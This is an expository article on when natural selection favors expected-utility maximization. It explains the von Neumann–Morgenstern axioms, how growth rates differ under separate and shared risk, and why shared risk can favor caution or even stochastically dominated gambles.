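# When natural selection favors expected-utility maximization

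## What does it mean for selection to favor a way of choosing?

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics of choice under risk, meaning choice between options whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities. Economists usually defend the theory with axioms, which are conditions on preferences that each look reasonable and together imply it. A smaller literature, on the border of economics and biology, studies how natural selection shapes attitudes to risk. Its models assume that individuals inherit their way of choosing between gambles and that the gambles affect how many offspring they leave. Selection favors the way of choosing that becomes the most common after many generations. Which one does so depends mainly on whether individuals face separate risks or shared ones. Selection favors maximizing expected utility when the risks are separate, but may not when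 they are shared.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call the axiomatic approach "creationist" because its practitioners assume preferences from the start and judge them by how plausible they seem. The label is mostly a tease, as they do not think the axiomatic and evolutionary approaches have to conflict. When each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's, both approaches lead to the same theory.

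### One gamble and four axioms

Suppose a coin toss pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails. It is worth £50 on average, yet many people would rather have a certain £40. Expected utility theory can account for this preference by assigning each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranking gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. If a person's utility for a sum of money is its square root, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, while the certain £40 has a utility of about 6.3, so she takes the £40. She would prefer any certain sum above £25 to the toss.

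She is cautious only because the square-root curve flattens as the sum grows, so that each further pound adds less utility than the one before. For someone whose curve steepens, the toss can be the better choice. Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the theory leaves no room for caution about utility itself, since a gamble with an expected utility of 5 is exactly as good as a certain outcome with a utility of 5.

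The square root was an arbitrary choice, and assigning numbers to outcomes at all needs a justification. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic one in 1944. They started from preferences between gambles and required those preferences to meet conditions that textbooks now usually present as four axioms.

Completeness means that, given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if she prefers C to B and B to A, then there is some probability at which a mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, then mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion leaves her preference unchanged.

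All four axioms have been doubted. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was the most questionable, since nobody will ever face many of the lotteries in the theory. Continuity seems wrong to people who would not risk their lives for £10 at any odds, although, as Stefánsson remarks, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note. Transitivity has the fewest opponents. A person who violates it can end up paying to trade around a circle of options, each time returning to where she began with less money.

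Most critics have targeted independence, because of an example that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In Stefánsson's version there are 34 tickets. One option pays £2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays £2,500 on 33 tickets and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain £2,400. If 66 tickets that pay nothing under either option are added, the choice is between a 34 percent chance of £2,400 and a 33 percent chance of £2,500, and many people now choose the £2,500. But the extra tickets are a common third gamble, mixed into both options in the same proportion, so anyone who switches violates independence, and no assignment of utilities to the three sums can reproduce both choices.

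Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is some utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, so a claim about utilities, which nobody can observe, can be restated as a claim about choices. The utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. Stefánsson adds an "often forgotten" fifth condition that only the final probabilities matter, not whether they come from one draw or from several in a row.

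### Comparing growth rates

The evolutionary models begin with a population whose members follow different rules for choosing between gambles. In the simplest version, each individual has one parent and follows that parent's rule exactly. Individuals with the same rule make up a type. In each generation, individuals face some gambles, choose according to their rule, and have a number of offspring that depends on the choice and on luck. The parents then die, and their offspring face the gambles next.

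Next, the modeler calculates how fast each type's numbers grow over many generations and compares the rates. The fastest-growing type eventually makes up almost all of the population, whatever the starting mixture. Saying that selection favors a way of choosing means only that those who choose this way outgrow the others. The method does not assume that anyone wants offspring or that a thoughtful person would find the winning rule sensible.

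Small differences in growth are enough. Let two types start with equal numbers, one multiplying by 3 in each generation and the other by 2.83. After *t* generations the ratio of their numbers is (3/2.83)<sup>*t*</sup>, which gives these shares:

| Generations | Ratio of faster to slower type | Share of the faster type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18 | 95% |
| 100 | about 340 | 99.7% |

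The slower type also grows in number. In theory, each of its founders has about 10<sup>45</sup> descendants after a hundred generations. No habitat could hold that many, but a shortage of food or space that cuts both types by the same proportion does not change their shares of the population.

### Many private coins or one shared coin

The factors 3 and 2.83 can come from gambles that look identical to each individual. Suppose every member of a type takes a gamble that brings four offspring on heads and two on tails.

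If each of a million individuals tosses her own coin, very nearly half will get heads, and the average number of offspring will typically differ from 3 by about 0.001. The type therefore almost exactly triples in every generation. Risk that is drawn separately for each individual is called idiosyncratic risk.

If a single toss instead decides for everyone, the whole type quadruples after heads and doubles after tails. One generation of each multiplies its numbers by 8, or by √8 (about 2.83) per generation, whereas private coins would have multiplied them by 9 over the two generations. Risk shared in this way is aggregate risk, which other writers call common, correlated or systematic risk. A drought is an aggregate risk, while the risk that a hunter twists an ankle is idiosyncratic. With either kind of coin, an individual has an even chance of four offspring or two, so she can't tell from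 her own odds which kind she faces.

The 3 is an arithmetic mean and the 2.83 is a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of a series of growth factors is their sum divided by their number. The geometric mean of *n* factors is the *n*th root of their product, which is the constant factor that would have led to the same final size. It is never above the arithmetic mean, and it falls further below as the factors vary more. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, compares two lineages over six generations, one with growth factors of 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and the other with 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4. The arithmetic mean is 2.5 for both, but the steadier lineage ends with 216 descendants and the more variable one with 64. A common approximation of the geometric mean takes the arithmetic mean and subtracts the variance divided by twice that mean. For the shared coin this gives 3 − 1/6, again about 2.83.

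Modelers generally use logarithms, which turn the product of growth factors into a sum. If the tosses are independent across generations, the average logarithm approaches a fixed value over time, which is the type's long-run growth rate. This rate is ln 3, or about 1.10, with private coins and ½ ln 4 + ½ ln 2, or about 1.04, with the shared coin.

Comparing the expected sizes of the types can be badly misleading, as shown by an example from the biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen that Sober (2001) repeats. Each year a population multiplies by 1.1 with probability 0.9 and by 0.3 with probability 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 1.02, so the expected size rises by 2 percent a year, but the geometric mean is only about 0.966. Over a century the expected size grows about sevenfold, while a typical population shrinks to about 3 percent of its original size. The expected size is high only because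 a few populations escape the bad years by chance and become enormous.

The geometric mean is a guide to the long run, which may be very far off. Stearns warns that when growth varies little and a bad year does not come for a long time, types that take risks can stay ahead of cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations.

Someone who chooses by a geometric mean can still be maximizing expected utility. Stearns traces this way of choosing to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a merchant with a cargo worth 10,000 rubles at sea. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, and insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500. Bernoulli compared the geometric means of the merchant's possible fortunes with and without insurance, and concluded that the merchant should insure if the rest of his wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. A merchant who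 follows this rule maximizes expected utility, with the logarithm of wealth as his utility. Whether a type that selection favors under shared risk also maximizes expected utility depends on what counts as the outcomes of its gambles.

### A short history

Biologists were using the geometric mean for fluctuating environments by the 1960s, mostly without mentioning Bernoulli. In *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain. The main starting point in economics is *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, in which Robson (1996) asked which attitude to gambles makes a type grow fastest. He derived expected utility for a fixed environment and a different criterion for a random one, where the fastest-growing type tolerates idiosyncratic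 risk better than aggregate risk. Robson and Robalino call the work that followed a "small but persistent literature". Robson and Samuelson (2011) surveyed the field in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, written for the *Handbook of Social Economics*. A bookseller lists their monograph of the same title (Robson and Samuelson 2026, Cambridge University Press) as not yet published, with a publication date of about September 30, 2026.

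### Choosing as if

Growth rates depend only on behavior. Two types that make the same choices in every situation leave the same numbers of offspring, even if they arrive at those choices differently, and if the choices satisfy the axioms, both types choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. A plant that keeps some of its seed dormant in case the year is dry may be following an excellent rule, but nobody thinks it calculates utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show how choices are made either, since it uses utility only as a numerical description of preferences. Stefánsson reports that many economists have been content with that because they wanted to represent and predict choices. Some philosophers object that we often also want to explain a choice, by saying that a person took an option because it had the highest expected utility for her.

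Robson and Robalino argue for the stronger claim about humans. They distinguish "representational" utility, which only describes choices, from "substantive" utility, which is measurable brain activity that drives choices. Their evolutionary argument for substantive utility is that individuals and natural selection have access to different information. The location of food changes too quickly for inheritance to track, so individuals have to learn it. The effect of a given food on the number of one's offspring may stay much the same for thousands of generations, and an individual with only a few offspring has hardly any data from which to learn it.

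Suppose option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these chances reversed. An individual who tries each option once, commits to the one that did better and breaks ties at random will settle on A only two times in three. The option she commits to will bring her 14/9 offspring on average. A type with an inborn preference for A averages 5/3, and so grows about 7 percent faster per generation. Inherited utilities for things like food, combined with learned probabilities of getting them, would therefore do better than learning everything from one's own offspring. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson 2001) had already made a similar case, and took utility to have the character of felt pleasure.

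In *Why the economic conception of human behaviour might lack a biological basis*, Vromen (2003) examined Robson's scenarios in detail and objected that they leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary work. He argued that including those ideas gives a somewhat different picture of human behavior. The comparison of growth rates needs only representational utility, so its results about attitudes to risk do not depend on whether Robson or Vromen is right about the brain.

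## When does selection favor expected-utility maximization?

Selection favors maximizing expected utility when individuals face separate risks, the population is large, and a given amount of a resource such as food has the same effect on the number of offspring in every generation. The utility function is then the fitness function, which gives the expected number of offspring for each amount of the resource an individual obtains. This result does not explain why an animal would have anything like a utility function, when a fixed response to each situation could produce the same behavior.

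### Why inherit a utility function?

Some animals manage with fixed responses. Moths fly toward light, and Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, presume that this helps them meet other moths, a benefit no moth could work out. Such a response works well as long as the situation stays the same for many generations. An inborn tendency to look for food by the river is useless once the river has dried up, and by the time selection has replaced it, the food may have moved again.

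The game theorist Ken Binmore compared natural selection and the individual to a principal and an agent, economists' terms for someone who delegates a task and someone who carries it out. Robson and Robalino illustrate the idea with a firm's owner, who sees only the profits, and its manager, who knows what happens from day to day. The owner designs a contract that gives the manager a reason to raise profits, rather than dictating every decision. In the evolutionary version, the individual knows where the food is this week, and an inherited utility function takes the place of the contract. That function reflects how food affected her ancestors' reproduction. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, treat the comparison as a metaphor for trial and error over many generations. They also point out that selection, unlike any employer, shapes what the agent wants.

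In Robson and Robalino's foraging model, an individual divides her time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each. If her inherited utility for each diet matches that diet's effect on reproduction, and she can observe the chance of finding each food in each place, she will pick the best places and the best division of her time, even in a landscape none of her ancestors saw.

Utilities also take less information to specify than a list of responses. Robson noted in 2001 that *N* possible meals make *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs to choose between. Covering every pair of a hundred meals would take 4,950 separate instructions, but only a hundred utilities and a general ability to pick the higher one. Utilities can replace the list because ranking meals by the number of offspring they lead to is transitive.

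An individual who inherited a desire for offspring, and valued food only as a means of having them, would have too few births to learn from. In the earlier example, an individual who tried options A and B once each settled on the worse one a third of the time. Trying each option ten times would cut her error rate to about 6.5 percent, but would produce thirty offspring on average, and an asexual parent in a population of constant size averages just one.

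Meals come much more often than births, so an individual who already likes food can quickly learn where to find it. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits, a species of songbird, chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some reward at first to gain information and came within 5 percent of the theoretical maximum. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, calls tastes like the one for food surrogate preferences. We eat because we feel hungry, without thinking about our energy reserves or our descendants.

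The best utility to attach to an act such as eating depends on what the individual already understands about its consequences. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, she decides whether to accept an option, such as eating, that may raise or lower her probability of surviving to reproduce. She values survival at 1 and eating at *y*, and she eats if *y* plus her estimate of the change in that probability is above zero. If her estimates are always right, the best value of *y* is zero. If they are always 0.1 too low, a *y* of 0.1 corrects every decision. But if her errors differ from one setting to another, no single *y* can correct them all.

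Samuelson and Swinkels argue that utility may then come to depend on which options are available. Suppose that signs of a dangerous hunt are usually reliable, but several years of plenty are poor evidence that there will be no famine next year. An individual who feels worse when she leaves an available steak uneaten will rarely pass up food in front of her. She can still call off a dangerous hunt, because staying home doesn't involve leaving a steak uneaten. Her utility from going hungry therefore depends on whether a steak is available.

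Rayo and Robson reach a result closer to the standard theory. Their individual also lacks the information accumulated over evolutionary time, but she draws correct conclusions from what she observes. Under certain regularity conditions, a utility function equal to her number of offspring plus a term that depends on her own action is enough to lead her to the best choice given both kinds of information. By her own estimate, however, she will sometimes give up offspring for food. Whether selection produces a stable utility function or one that changes with the available options therefore depends largely on how well individuals process information.

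Robson and Robalino also describe direct evidence of utility in animals. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) had two monkeys choose between gambles over juice and guaranteed amounts of juice, and used these choices to calculate a utility function for each monkey. The functions predicted the monkeys' choices in other gambles. The researchers also recorded neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger. When juice arrived unexpectedly, the neurons' firing varied with the amount in much the same way as the calculated utility. This suggests that the brain represents something like utility, though two monkeys are a small sample and neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine does.

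### From separate risks to expected utility

Let *f* be the fitness function, so that an individual who obtains *r* units of food has *f*(*r*) offspring on average. Suppose that every member of a large type takes the same gamble, which brings *r*₁ units with probability *q*₁, *r*₂ units with probability *q*₂, and so on, and that each member draws separately. By the law of large numbers, luck averages out, as it did with the private coins. A share of about *q*₁ of the members will therefore obtain *r*₁ and have *f*(*r*₁) offspring on average, a share of about *q*₂ will obtain *r*₂ and have *f*(*r*₂), and so on. In each generation, the type multiplies its numbers by approximately

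*q*₁*f*(*r*₁) + *q*₂*f*(*r*₂) + … = E[*f*(*r*)],

where E stands for the expected value. Because the factor is nearly the same in every generation, its arithmetic and geometric means coincide, and the fastest-growing type is the one that always takes the gamble with the highest E[*f*(*r*)]. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern formula with *f* as the utility function.

For example, let *f*(*r*) = √*r*, so that four times as much food brings twice as many offspring. A guaranteed 9 units brings 3 offspring. An even chance of 0 or 25 units averages 12.5 units of food but only ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5 offspring. If two types start with equal numbers, the type that takes the guaranteed 9 units outnumbers the type that gambles by about six to one after ten generations.

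The winning type is averse to risk in food but neutral to risk in offspring. It would be indifferent between the gamble and a certain 6.25 units of food, which is half the gamble's average but brings the same 2.5 offspring. Any type that accepted fewer offspring on average in return for less variation in their number would be outcompeted.

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, compares a certain 5 units of food with an even chance of 1 or 9. He thinks it quite plausible that additional food brings diminishing returns in offspring, in which case selection favors the certain 5 units. For example, if the number of offspring is the square root of the units of food, the certain option yields about 2.24 offspring and the gamble yields 2 on average. If offspring are proportional to food, the two options are equally good as long as the risks are independent between individuals.

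Where the fitness function gets steeper, the same formula favors gambling. Suppose an animal cannot breed on less than 10 units and has two offspring if it finds at least that much. A guaranteed 9 units then leaves it with no offspring, while an even chance of 0 or 25 gives it one on average.

Types that choose by E[*f*(*r*)] also satisfy the independence axiom, and the Allais example shows why. In that example, 66 of the 100 tickets paid nothing under either option. If a large type faced the same lottery with food in place of money, about 66 percent of its members would draw one of those tickets, and the type's choice would not affect how many offspring they had. Any difference in growth would come only from the other 34 percent, so adding the 66 tickets could not reverse which choice is better.

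Real animals don't always choose this way. Okasha cites experiments by Kagel, Battalio and Green in which rats violated independence in broadly the same pattern as people. The derivation shows what selection favors under certain conditions, and the rats' ancestors may not have met them:

- Offspring inherit the rule of choice unchanged from a single parent, and everyone reproduces once, at the same age.
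- Each member's luck is independent of everyone else's, both in how much food she finds and in how many offspring she has with it.
- The type has enough members for their luck to average out, since variation in offspring is a disadvantage in itself in a small population.
- The fitness function is the same for all members and in all generations, and depends only on what the individual herself obtains.
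- Individuals choose as if they knew the true probabilities.
- Mutation has at some point produced the best rule, or one that leads to the same choices.

Robson's 1996 model does not require a large population. Types can start with few members and may die out. Robson found that the type with the highest expected number of offspring is still selected, provided the population as a whole survives.

Even when all the conditions hold, the argument applies only to gambles that individuals actually face. A type that ranks familiar gambles by E[*f*(*r*)] but chooses badly among unfamiliar ones will grow as fast as a consistent maximizer until its surroundings change. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, modeled unfamiliar gambles as a bandit problem, in which an individual chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs have unknown probabilities. He proved that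 a simple rule of thumb does as well as possible over a large number of trials if it uses the expected rate of producing offspring as its utility function. The rule requires no beliefs about the probabilities. He also proved the converse, that anyone whose rule does as well as possible for every set of payoff probabilities must be choosing as if she had that utility function.

The converse singles out expected-utility maximization, but only if a rule must succeed under all possible probabilities, and no lineage has ever faced them all. For a type that has lived in a narrow range of conditions, a cruder rule may have done just as well.

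### Derivations from survival and from Savage's axioms

Karni and Schmeidler (1986), in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, reached expected utility from a different biological assumption, which concerns survival. In their model, as Robson describes it, an individual gambles with her wealth in each of several periods, dies if it falls to zero, and maximizes her probability of living to the end. Suppose that she has a 90 percent chance of surviving the remaining periods if she enters them with 10 units of wealth, and a 60 percent chance with 4 units. An even chance of 10 units or nothing then gives her a 45 percent chance of survival, so she should prefer 4 units for certain. Her overall chance of survival is always a probability-weighted average of her chances at each level of wealth, so those chances serve as the utilities.

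This argument does not need a large population, but it assumes that the individual maximizes survival. If survival and reproduction conflict, a type that lives long and has few offspring will lose ground to one that takes more risks and breeds faster. Sinn groups the model with earlier work by McAfee (1984), who also based expected utility on self-preservation.

William Cooper's 1987 derivation used expected offspring. He tried to derive the statistician Leonard Savage's more demanding theory, in which the probabilities are not given and an individual's choices reveal both her utilities and her degrees of belief. Cooper allowed for both shared and separate risks, but assumed that a single type has the highest expected number of offspring in every environment. Such a type outgrows its rivals in both wet and dry years, so the method of averaging growth across years does not matter. Robson concluded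 that Cooper's result is essentially a consequence of the law of large numbers.

In *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, Cooper (2009) later stated the result as a theorem that organisms conform to Savage's postulates if their strategies for choosing are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare mutant cannot displace them. The proof, in the book's *Appendix* (2009), assumes the conditions of what he calls Model 1. *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* sets out a more ambitious program, in which the theory of rational choice would reduce to a more general account of rationality supplied by evolutionary theory. The axioms would then have authority only to the extent that the biological conditions behind them hold.

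### Adjusting to observed conditions

It is unrealistic to assume that the fitness function never changes, because the same meal can raise fitness more in some years than in others. Individuals can adjust their choices if they see what kind of year it is before they choose. Suppose the fitness function is √*r* in mild years, as before, but in cold years an animal uses 8 units of food to keep warm. It then has √(*r* − 8) offspring on average, or none if it finds less than 8 units. Mild and cold years are equally common, and the choice is again between a certain 9 units and an even chance of 0 or 25.

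| Rule | Offspring in a mild year | Offspring in a cold year | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe 9 units | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Always gamble | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.27 |
| Play safe in mild years, gamble in cold ones | 3 | 2.06 | 2.49 |

If the two types start out equal in number, then after a hundred generations with equal numbers of mild and cold years, the type that responds to the weather outnumbers the type that always gambles by about 9,000 to one. Robson and Robalino show that the advantage is general. If one gamble brings more expected offspring in one environment and another brings more in the other, a type that observes the environment and picks accordingly grows faster than either type with a fixed choice, however common each environment is. This is because it does at least as well as each of them in both environments and better in one.

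All the animals face the same weather, so this example includes a shared risk. But they see the weather before they choose, and the only uncertainty left is whether each will find food, which is independent across animals. The best rule in any given year is therefore still to maximize expected offspring. The advantage also depends on reading the year correctly. A population that mistook every mild year for a cold one and every cold year for a mild one would grow by a factor of only 1.58, which is worse than ignoring the weather.

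Biologists use the term plasticity for the ability to change behavior or development in response to conditions. Robson and Robalino give the example of North American red squirrels. When a warming climate made spruce cones more abundant, females had their first young 18 days earlier on average. This change in timing shows that behavior can track conditions, but it is not direct evidence about attitudes to risk.

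If attitudes to risk are also plastic, two individuals with the same inherited rule can make opposite choices about the same food gamble, one in a mild year and the other in a cold year. Both maximize expected utility when outcomes are defined by the kind of year as well as the amount of food, but their preferences would look inconsistent to an observer who recorded only the amount.

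## What changes when everyone faces the same risk?

When everyone faces the same risk, the type with the most expected offspring can lose to a type with fewer. Selection still favors the highest long-run growth rate, but that rate now depends on how good and bad generations combine. In the example of mild and cold years, the animals saw the weather before they chose, so they no longer faced the shared part of the risk. The results below concern individuals who have to choose before that part is resolved.

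### The growth formula

Most real gambles combine both kinds of risk. A dry year is bad for every member of a type, but some members still find food and others do not. Let ω stand for the shared state, such as a wet or a dry year, and let *m*(ω) be the average number of offspring per member in that state. If the type is large, private luck averages out within the generation, and the type multiplies its numbers by almost exactly *m*(ω). After *T* generations its size is

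*N*<sub>T</sub> = *N*<sub>0</sub> × *m*(ω<sub>1</sub>) × *m*(ω<sub>2</sub>) × … × *m*(ω<sub>T</sub>).

The long-run growth rate again comes from the average logarithm of these factors. If the states are independent across generations, the law of large numbers applies a second time, now to generations instead of members, and the average approaches

E<sub>ω</sub>[ln *m*(ω)],

the expected value, over the shared states, of the logarithm of mean offspring. Sadowski and Sarver (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, give the same two-step argument and credit the criterion to Robson's 1996 paper. Robson and Robalino note that the states need not be independent. Dry years may come in runs, as long as each state has a settled long-run frequency.

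The logarithm applies only to the shared part of the risk because offspring add up across families within a generation, while growth factors multiply across generations. Suppose that in a wet year half the members have six offspring and half have two, and that in a dry year half have three and half have one. The type then multiplies by 4 in a wet year and by 2 in a dry year. If wet and dry years are equally common, its long-run growth factor is √8, or about 2.83, per generation. Taking the logarithm of each individual's own number would give the fourth root of 6 × 2 × 3 × 1, about 2.45, which is too low. In a wet year, the members with six offspring make up for those with two. No members make up for a dry year in this way, and every later generation is smaller than it would have been had that year been wet.

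If there is no shared risk, there is only one state, and the formula reduces to the logarithm of mean offspring. This ranks gambles the same way mean offspring does, which matches the result for separate risks. If all the risk is shared, every member has the same number of offspring, and the type should maximize the expected logarithm of that number. This is why the toss for two or four offspring multiplied the type by 9 over two typical generations with private coins but by 8 with a shared one. One extra offspring for everyone raises the factor from 2 to 3 in a bad generation, a 50% increase, but from 4 to 5 in a good generation, a 25% increase.

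Changing the form of private risk doesn't affect growth as long as the mean number of offspring in each state stays the same. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) uses this to simplify its model, treating an option as safe if the mean is the same in every state, even when the individuals who take it have very different numbers of offspring.

### Two reasons for caution about food

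The formula also applies to gambles over food. Let the fitness function *f*(*r*) be √*r*, and take the earlier even chance of 1 or 9 units, which averages 5. If luck is private, the gamble brings 2 offspring on average, the same as a guaranteed 4 units. If luck is shared, the growth factor is √(1 × 3), about 1.73, the same as for a guaranteed 3 units. The favored type would therefore give up as much as one unit of average food to avoid the private gamble, and as much as two to avoid the shared one.

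Economists measure aversion to risk by how sharply the utility curve bends, using the coefficient −*u*″/*u*′, where *u*′ is the curve's slope and *u*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) shows that the coefficient for shared risk exceeds the one for private risk by *f*′/*f*, the proportional gain in offspring per unit of extra food. With the square-root function, the private-risk coefficient and *f*′/*f* both equal 1/(2*r*), so sharing the risk doubles the coefficient.

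Okasha connects this to an old dispute about what risk aversion is. Allais thought that a person could turn down a gamble for two reasons: because additional money was worth less and less to her, or because she disliked risk as such. Expected utility theory doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Okasha retells a story by Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who prefers one copy of a book to a coin toss for three copies. A utility theorist calls him risk-averse, but the gambler replies that he just has no use for a second copy.

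In evolution, the two reasons for caution are separate. Diminishing returns favor caution even when each individual's luck is independent. If offspring are proportional to food, that reason disappears, but the type should still avoid the shared gamble on 1 or 9 units, which is then worth only √(1 × 9) = 3 units. This second reason doesn't depend on how useful food is to the individual who eats it.

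### When the worst outcome is zero

A parent with an even chance of leaving no offspring or two leaves one on average. If a million individuals of one type each take this gamble independently, their number will stay near a million for a long time, typically drifting by about 0.3 percent over ten generations. Chance will eventually eliminate the type because its average growth is exactly zero, but this will usually take more than a million generations.

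If a single coin toss determines everyone's outcome in each generation, the first tails wipes out the type. It survives ten generations only if all ten tosses are heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. In that case it grows to 1,024 million, so its expected size is still one million. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the growth formula ranks the shared gamble below every option that always leaves some offspring.

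When everyone faces the same risk, a high average number of offspring does not protect a type from extinction. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) gives an example in which the weather is sunny with probability 0.8 and rainy with probability 0.2. One action produces three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and another does the reverse. Always taking the first action produces 2.4 offspring on average, compared with 0.6 for the second. The type that always takes the first action wins easily if each individual has separate weather, but it has only about a 1 percent chance of lasting twenty generations if all individuals share the same weather. It could avoid extinction if its members divided themselves between the two actions, for instance by choosing at random.

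Real disasters usually leave survivors, but a shared risk can still lower a population's growth rate much more than an independent one. Robson and Robalino consider a catastrophe that strikes in one year out of a hundred and spares 3 percent of the population. It adds about one percentage point to each individual's yearly risk of death. Independent deaths at that rate would lower the growth rate by about one percentage point, but because these deaths all come at once, they lower it by 0.01 × ln(1/0.03), or about 3.5 points.

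A catastrophe that strikes once in twenty years and spares half the population adds 2.5 points to each individual's yearly risk. An individual concerned only with her own survival would much prefer the rarer catastrophe, but the two are about equally bad for the growth of her type.

Nobody knows how often our ancestors faced disasters like these. Robson and Robalino cite genetic work by Hu and colleagues suggesting that our ancestors' population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. If that estimate is right, the rarer catastrophe in their example is plausible.

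### Choosing the worse gamble

Shared risk can make selection favor an option that looks worse to every individual. Suppose members of a type can choose between two gambles. In the private gamble, each tosses her own coin and has four offspring on heads or two on tails. In the shared gamble, a single coin toss determines whether everyone has four offspring or two, but each member also has a separate one-in-ten chance of one more.

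The shared gamble is better for each individual taken alone:

| Chance of having at least | Private gamble | Shared gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 offspring | 100% | 100% |
| 3 offspring | 50% | 55% |
| 4 offspring | 50% | 50% |
| 5 offspring | 0% | 5% |

One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome level, it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding that level, and for some level a higher chance. Here the shared gamble dominates, so anyone who wanted more offspring and considered only her own prospects would take it, whether she was cautious or reckless.

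Selection favors the private gamble. The type that takes it triples in every generation. The type that takes the shared gamble multiplies by either 4.1 or 2.1 in each generation, so its long-run growth factor is √(4.1 × 2.1), or about 2.93, per generation. If the two types start out equal in number, the private gamblers outnumber the others by about nine to one after a hundred generations, half with heads and half with tails.

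The shared gamble would grow faster only if the extra offspring came with a probability above about 0.16, instead of 0.1. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, call this kind of compensation an evolutionary risk premium, by analogy with the higher average return that investors demand from risky assets.

No attitude to risk, however unusual, can account for the choice if it ranks gambles by the individual's own chances alone. Without the extra chance, a type that takes a private coin toss for two or four offspring grows by a factor of 3, and one that takes a shared toss grows by a factor of 2.83. A third option, in which each member separately has three offspring with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1, gives a factor of 2.9. Selection therefore favors the private toss over the third option, and the third option over the shared toss. But the two tosses give the individual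 exactly the same chances, and no ranking can place those chances both above and below the third option.

This argument rules out both expected utility over one's own offspring and rival theories that start from the same information. Okasha argues that evolution under risk resembles these rivals more than it resembles expected utility theory. In many of them, a person multiplies the utility of each prize by a decision weight, which may differ from the prize's probability. Such a theory can reproduce the choices that selection favors only if the weights also depend on how others of the same type fare. Robson and Robalino conclude that the favored preferences are "not purely selfish", because an individual's own distribution of offspring does not determine them. An expected-utility theory could still fit these preferences if it counted other individuals' results as part of the outcome, so whether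 the preferences are incoherent is a separate question.

An individual who turns down the dominating gamble gives up a tenth of an offspring on average, which can look like self-sacrifice for the group. Zhang and colleagues argue that explaining such behavior doesn't require a separate process of group selection. In their model, individuals act independently and without regard for one another, and ordinary selection on inherited behavior produces what looks like cooperation. The same is true here. The individual who takes the private gamble need not know that she has relatives or care about them.

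### Partly shared luck

Between the two extremes, the harm from risk depends on how much of it the members share. Suppose the common coin decides the results for a given fraction of members each generation, while the rest toss their own coins. Each member still has an even chance of two offspring or four.

| Members whose result the common coin decides | Type's factor after heads | Type's factor after tails | Long-run growth factor |
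|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2.99 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.96 |
| 75% | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.90 |
| All | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |

The loss grows roughly with the square of the fraction of individuals whose outcome the coin decides. It is therefore very small when the coin decides for only a few, and about four times as large when it decides for everyone as when it decides for half. The type should refuse the half-shared gamble only if it can get a guaranteed average of more than 2.96, but it should refuse the fully shared gamble for a guaranteed average of 2.83.

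In *The origin of risk aversion*, Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) develop this idea with a model in which individuals choose between two actions. Selection makes individuals indifferent to risk in their number of offspring when the risk is idiosyncratic, and averse to it when the risk is systematic, their term for shared. More generally, the statistical properties of reproduction determine how risk-averse individuals become and which utility functions they evolve. On this account, populations could differ in caution because their ancestors faced different mixtures of risk.

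An MIT Sloan article about the research warns that poorly managed systematic risk can make people more risk-averse, which raises borrowing costs and slows growth. The model gives only limited support for this. In the model, attitudes toward risk change over generations because some types have more offspring than others. A change within a few years would need a faster mechanism, such as learning or imitation.

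The model of Zhang and colleagues also raises the question of whether individuals can tell shared risks from separate ones. *The origin of risk aversion* explains a general level of caution, while Robson's result concerns different attitudes to two gambles with the same odds. *To maximize or randomize?* points out that people may not recognize in daily life which risks others share, and may apply habits suited to shared risks to separate ones.

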